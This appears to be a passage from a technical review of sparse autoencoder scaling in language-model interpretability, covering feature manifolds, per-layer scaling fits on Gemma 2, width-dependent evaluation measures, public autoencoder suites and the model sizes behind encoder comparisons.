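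Some features may form circles or higher-dimensional curved surfaces, called feature manifolds, rather than single directions. A cyclic concept such as the day of the week, for example, can lie on a circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath studied the effect of feature manifolds on scaling in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025).

A circle shows the basic problem. Suppose its points have length one and one latent is active at a time. Eight evenly spaced atoms leave an average error of 5.0 per cent of the squared length, 16 leave 1.3 per cent and 32 leave 0.3 per cent. Each doubling divides the error by about four. On a surface with $q$ dimensions, however, $N$ atoms have to cover much more space, and the error falls only like

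$$N^{-2/q}.$$

With ten dimensions, doubling the number of atoms removes just 13 per cent of the error.

A surface can also use up latents that rarer features need. Suppose a surface is present on 1 per cent of tokens and contributes an error of $0.01\,N^{-2/q}$ when it has $N$ atoms. Training can assign another atom either to the surface or to a separate feature of strength 1 that occurs on one token in a million. Assigning it to the surface reduces the error more until the surface has about 27 atoms if $q=1$, 290 if $q=4$ and 560 if $q=10$. If the separate feature occurs on only one token in 10 million, these thresholds rise to about 58, 1,360 and 3,840 atoms.

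As a dictionary widens, it therefore assigns more latents to the surfaces as well as to rarer features. If the $i$-th most common separate feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, nearly all the new latents eventually go to the surfaces whenever $2/q<\alpha$. Most of a very wide dictionary could then consist of small variations on a few features. Whether this happens in real dictionaries depends on the dimensions of the surfaces and the frequencies of the features, and neither is known for a language model.

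### Fitting a scaling law at every layer

Gao and colleagues fitted their joint law at one depth of GPT-4. Zaher and colleagues repeated the exercise at all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 public JumpReLU autoencoders. At most layers only two widths were available (16K and 65K latents for the smaller model, 16K and 128K for the larger), so they left out the floor and fitted

$$\ln L=a+\beta_n\ln n+\beta_k\ln k+\gamma\ln n\,\ln k$$

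separately at each layer. Their error is relative to the squared length of each activation, and they discarded extreme tokens before averaging.

They compared the resulting width exponents at $k=50$ with measurements of the activations' shape. Intrinsic dimension counts the directions in which an activation can vary locally, and curvature measures how far its neighbours depart from a flat plane. On the 9B model, curvature alone explained 93 per cent of the variation in the exponent between layers, and 87 per cent when they predicted each layer from the others. The figures for intrinsic dimension were 81 and 74 per cent. Extra width helped least in the middle and final layers.

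Geometry changes steadily with depth, so it might only be a proxy for a layer's position. To test this, Zaher and colleagues held out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted them from the rest. A model based on dimension and curvature explained 83 per cent of the variation in one language model and 96 per cent in the other, more than any curve based on depth alone. This is good evidence that geometry carries information specific to each layer, at least within the Gemma 2 family.

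They also report that the exponent five-sixths of the way through Gemma is within about 0.03 of GPT-4's value of 0.181. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4's exponent comes from a fit with a floor and Gemma's does not. Leaving out the floor makes the same curve look much flatter. Applying the Gemma method to GPT-4's formula at 16K and 128K latents gives an apparent exponent of only 0.10.

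The floor also complicates the role of curvature. To separate it from dimension, Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces in 128 dimensions, each with 4 to 16 dimensions of its own, and trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents and 256 to 4,096 atoms. For surfaces with at least seven dimensions:

| Outcome | Variation explained by dimension alone | By curvature alone | By both |
|---|---|---|---|
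| How fast error fell with width | 82% | 9% | 90% |
| Error at the largest width | 23% | 51% | 76% |

The surface's dimension mainly determined how quickly reconstruction improved as the dictionary grew, and the error floor that remained depended mainly on curvature. Curvature probably predicts the Gemma exponents so well because layers with a higher floor appear to have shallower scaling curves when the fit omits the floor. The autoencoders reconstructed completely flat surfaces almost perfectly, as expected, because 32 active atoms can easily span a flat 16-dimensional space.

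Direct evidence of a floor in Gemma comes from only six layers that have autoencoders of at least three widths. The estimated floors were higher in layers with higher dimension and curvature. The wider autoencoders also had different training budgets, so the fits describe these releases and not what full training would achieve.

If curvature does cause the remaining error, a stronger encoder can do little to reduce it, because any sum of $k$ atoms lies in a flat space of at most $k$ dimensions. The linear decoder and the small number of active atoms would together limit reconstruction, even with the best possible atoms.

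### Which measures improve with width

Gao and colleagues found that, on GPT-2 Small, using more latents generally improved results on all their tests, as well as reconstruction. In one test, they looked for the single latent that best predicted each of 61 labelled properties. In another, they switched off one latent at a time and measured what share of the output vocabulary this affected. TopK latents affected 10 to 14 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for single entries of the activation vector.

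They also replaced the latents with values predicted from short token patterns, then ran the rest of the model on the result. Wider and sparser autoencoders preserved the model's predictions better in this test, which is stricter than scoring the descriptions alone.

Wider dictionaries contain more specific latents, which are harder to describe precisely. Gao and colleagues mention a latent active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well on an earlier automated test, although it covers many cases where the latent is inactive. Tests that mainly reward finding active examples will miss more such errors as latents become narrower.

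| Measure | Effect of more latents | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction at a fixed L0 | Better | GPT-4 |
| Best single latent for a labelled property | Better | GPT-2 Small |
| Fit of short token patterns | Better | GPT-2 Small |
| Hedging | Less | Gemma-2-2B |
| Automated explanation score | Little change | Gemma 3 1B |
| Absorption | More | Gemma-2-2B |
| Features shared between runs | Fewer | Pythia-160M |
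| Dead latents | More, without good countermeasures | Claude 3 Sonnet |

The measures that worsen as dictionaries grow mostly concern whether a latent keeps the same meaning across contexts and training runs. Someone who wants to know whether the model represents a rare concept has reason to prefer a wide dictionary, since Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts needed wider dictionaries to get their own latents. A narrower dictionary or Matryoshka training may be better for getting one dependable latent for a common concept.

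A wider dictionary can even make reconstruction worse. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 16K and 65K latents on Qwen3-1.7B. On attention outputs, the wider ones preserved the language model's predictions less reliably at the same L0, and one early layer had unusually low explained variance. The researchers suspect feature splitting and absorption. Insufficient training is at least as plausible, because they list the same 5 billion tokens for both widths, and the wider dictionary has four times as many latents to train.

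### The large open suites

Most researchers lack the compute to train autoencoders at every layer of a large model, so they rely on public collections. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Gemma Scope for Gemma 2, and Llama Scope followed for Llama 3.1 8B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every size of Gemma 3. In 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope*, and He and colleagues described a separate suite for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

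| Suite | Language models | Latents per autoencoder | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 32K and 128K | TopK |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, some layers of 27B | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3: 270M to 27B | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5: 1.7B to 27B, and mixtures of experts with 30B and 35B | 32K to 128K | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct | Qwen3: 1.7B, 4B, first nine layers of 8B | 16K and 65K | JumpReLU |

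Announced feature totals can make dictionaries seem wider than they are. Google DeepMind (2024) counted more than 30 million features in Gemma Scope, but these were spread over more than 400 autoencoders, and it noted that many probably overlap. The "millions" in He and colleagues' title is also a total across many small dictionaries. By contrast, Anthropic's largest autoencoder had 34 million latents for a single layer.

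The widest dictionaries cover few layers. Gemma Scope 2 has dictionaries of 16K and 256K latents at every layer, but dictionaries of 1 million at only four layers in each model. *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven models, but only the residual stream, and reaches 128K latents only for the mixture-of-experts models.

These results do not show which selection rule is better. Qwen3-1.7B has both TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, but the TopK ones were trained on the base model's activations using private data, and the JumpReLU ones on the instruction-tuned model's activations using public educational text. Their widths and L0 values also differ. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues combine JumpReLU with Matryoshka training and a penalty on latents that activate very often. They were able to eliminate all latents active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, but the suite does not isolate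 the effect of each change.

Differences in data preparation also make autoencoders harder to compare. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) re-measured 44 released autoencoders on the same text, together with six from the Qwen suite. The Qwen team filtered out activations with unusually large norms during training but did not state the threshold, so others cannot fully reproduce its training conditions. Such activations can dominate an average error. For one Gemma 2 autoencoder with 38 active latents, the unexplained share of the variance was 0.226 overall and 0.238 by the paper's alternative measure of content. The difference is small in this case, but similar in size to many reported gains from new designs.

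### The record of model sizes

The evidence for stronger encoders comes almost entirely from small language models. The table lists the largest model in each of the main comparisons.

| Comparison | Largest language model |
|---|---|
| Encoder with a hidden layer against one pass | GPT-2 Small |
| Five learned steps against one pass | Pythia-160M |
| Training with matching pursuit against one pass | Gemma-2-2B |
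| Refining the codes of a trained autoencoder with ISTA | Gemma-2-2B |
| Encoders that share or route their computation | Gemma-2-2B |
| Classical dictionary learning against an autoencoder | Gemma-2-2B |
| Atoms confined to averages of the data | Pythia-160M |
| Penalty on similar atoms | Llama-3-8B |
| Frozen encoder against frozen decoder | Llama-3-8B |
| Gated selection against ReLU | Gemma-7B |
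| Scoring by direction against inner products | Qwen3-8B |
| TopK against ReLU | GPT-4 |

All the results listed here for deeper or iterative encoders come from models with at most about 2 billion parameters. ITDA's iterative codes have been used on far larger models, but ITDA was compared with ordinary autoencoders only on Pythia and Gemma 2. The evidence from larger models is slightly better for changes to the decoder and best for changes to the selection rule.

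TopK provides the clearest evidence that a ranking holds at larger scale. Gao and colleagues found that TopK disturbed the language model's predictions less than other activation functions did at the same reconstruction error, on both GPT-2 Small and GPT-4, though they are less confident in the GPT-4 runs. On GPT-2, TopK's reconstruction advantage over ReLU also grew with dictionary size, so small dictionaries understated the benefit in this case.

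Korznikov and colleagues' rankings of BatchTopK, OrtSAE and Matryoshka on reconstruction and on absorption were the same for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. This is only a fourfold increase in parameters, but the rankings held across two model families.

Other results depended on the language model: whether a frozen encoder or a frozen decoder did better at probing, how much scoring by direction helped, and Matryoshka's lead in removing false cues. Each comparison changes the model family along with the size, so none shows that size caused the differences.

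Some comparisons have no clear winner even at one size. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the results for BatchTopK and JumpReLU on Gemma-2-2B as mixed when the two are compared by how much they degrade the language model's predictions.

Wang and colleagues trained five designs on models of up to 9 billion parameters, but gave every dictionary 16,384 latents. That is about seven latents per dimension for Gemma-2-2B and fewer than five for Gemma-2-9B, so a change in the ranking of the designs could come from the larger model or from the relatively narrower dictionary.

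The comparison between one-pass and iterative encoders could shift in either direction in larger models. On SynthSAEBench, matching pursuit fitted interference less as the number of dimensions grew, so wider activations might suit it better. But that test kept the number of features fixed, and a larger model probably represents more of them. Separating these effects would require training both kinds of encoder on several sizes of the same model family, with dictionary width and L0 varied at each size. The Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families are suitable, and their public one-pass autoencoders could serve as starting points.
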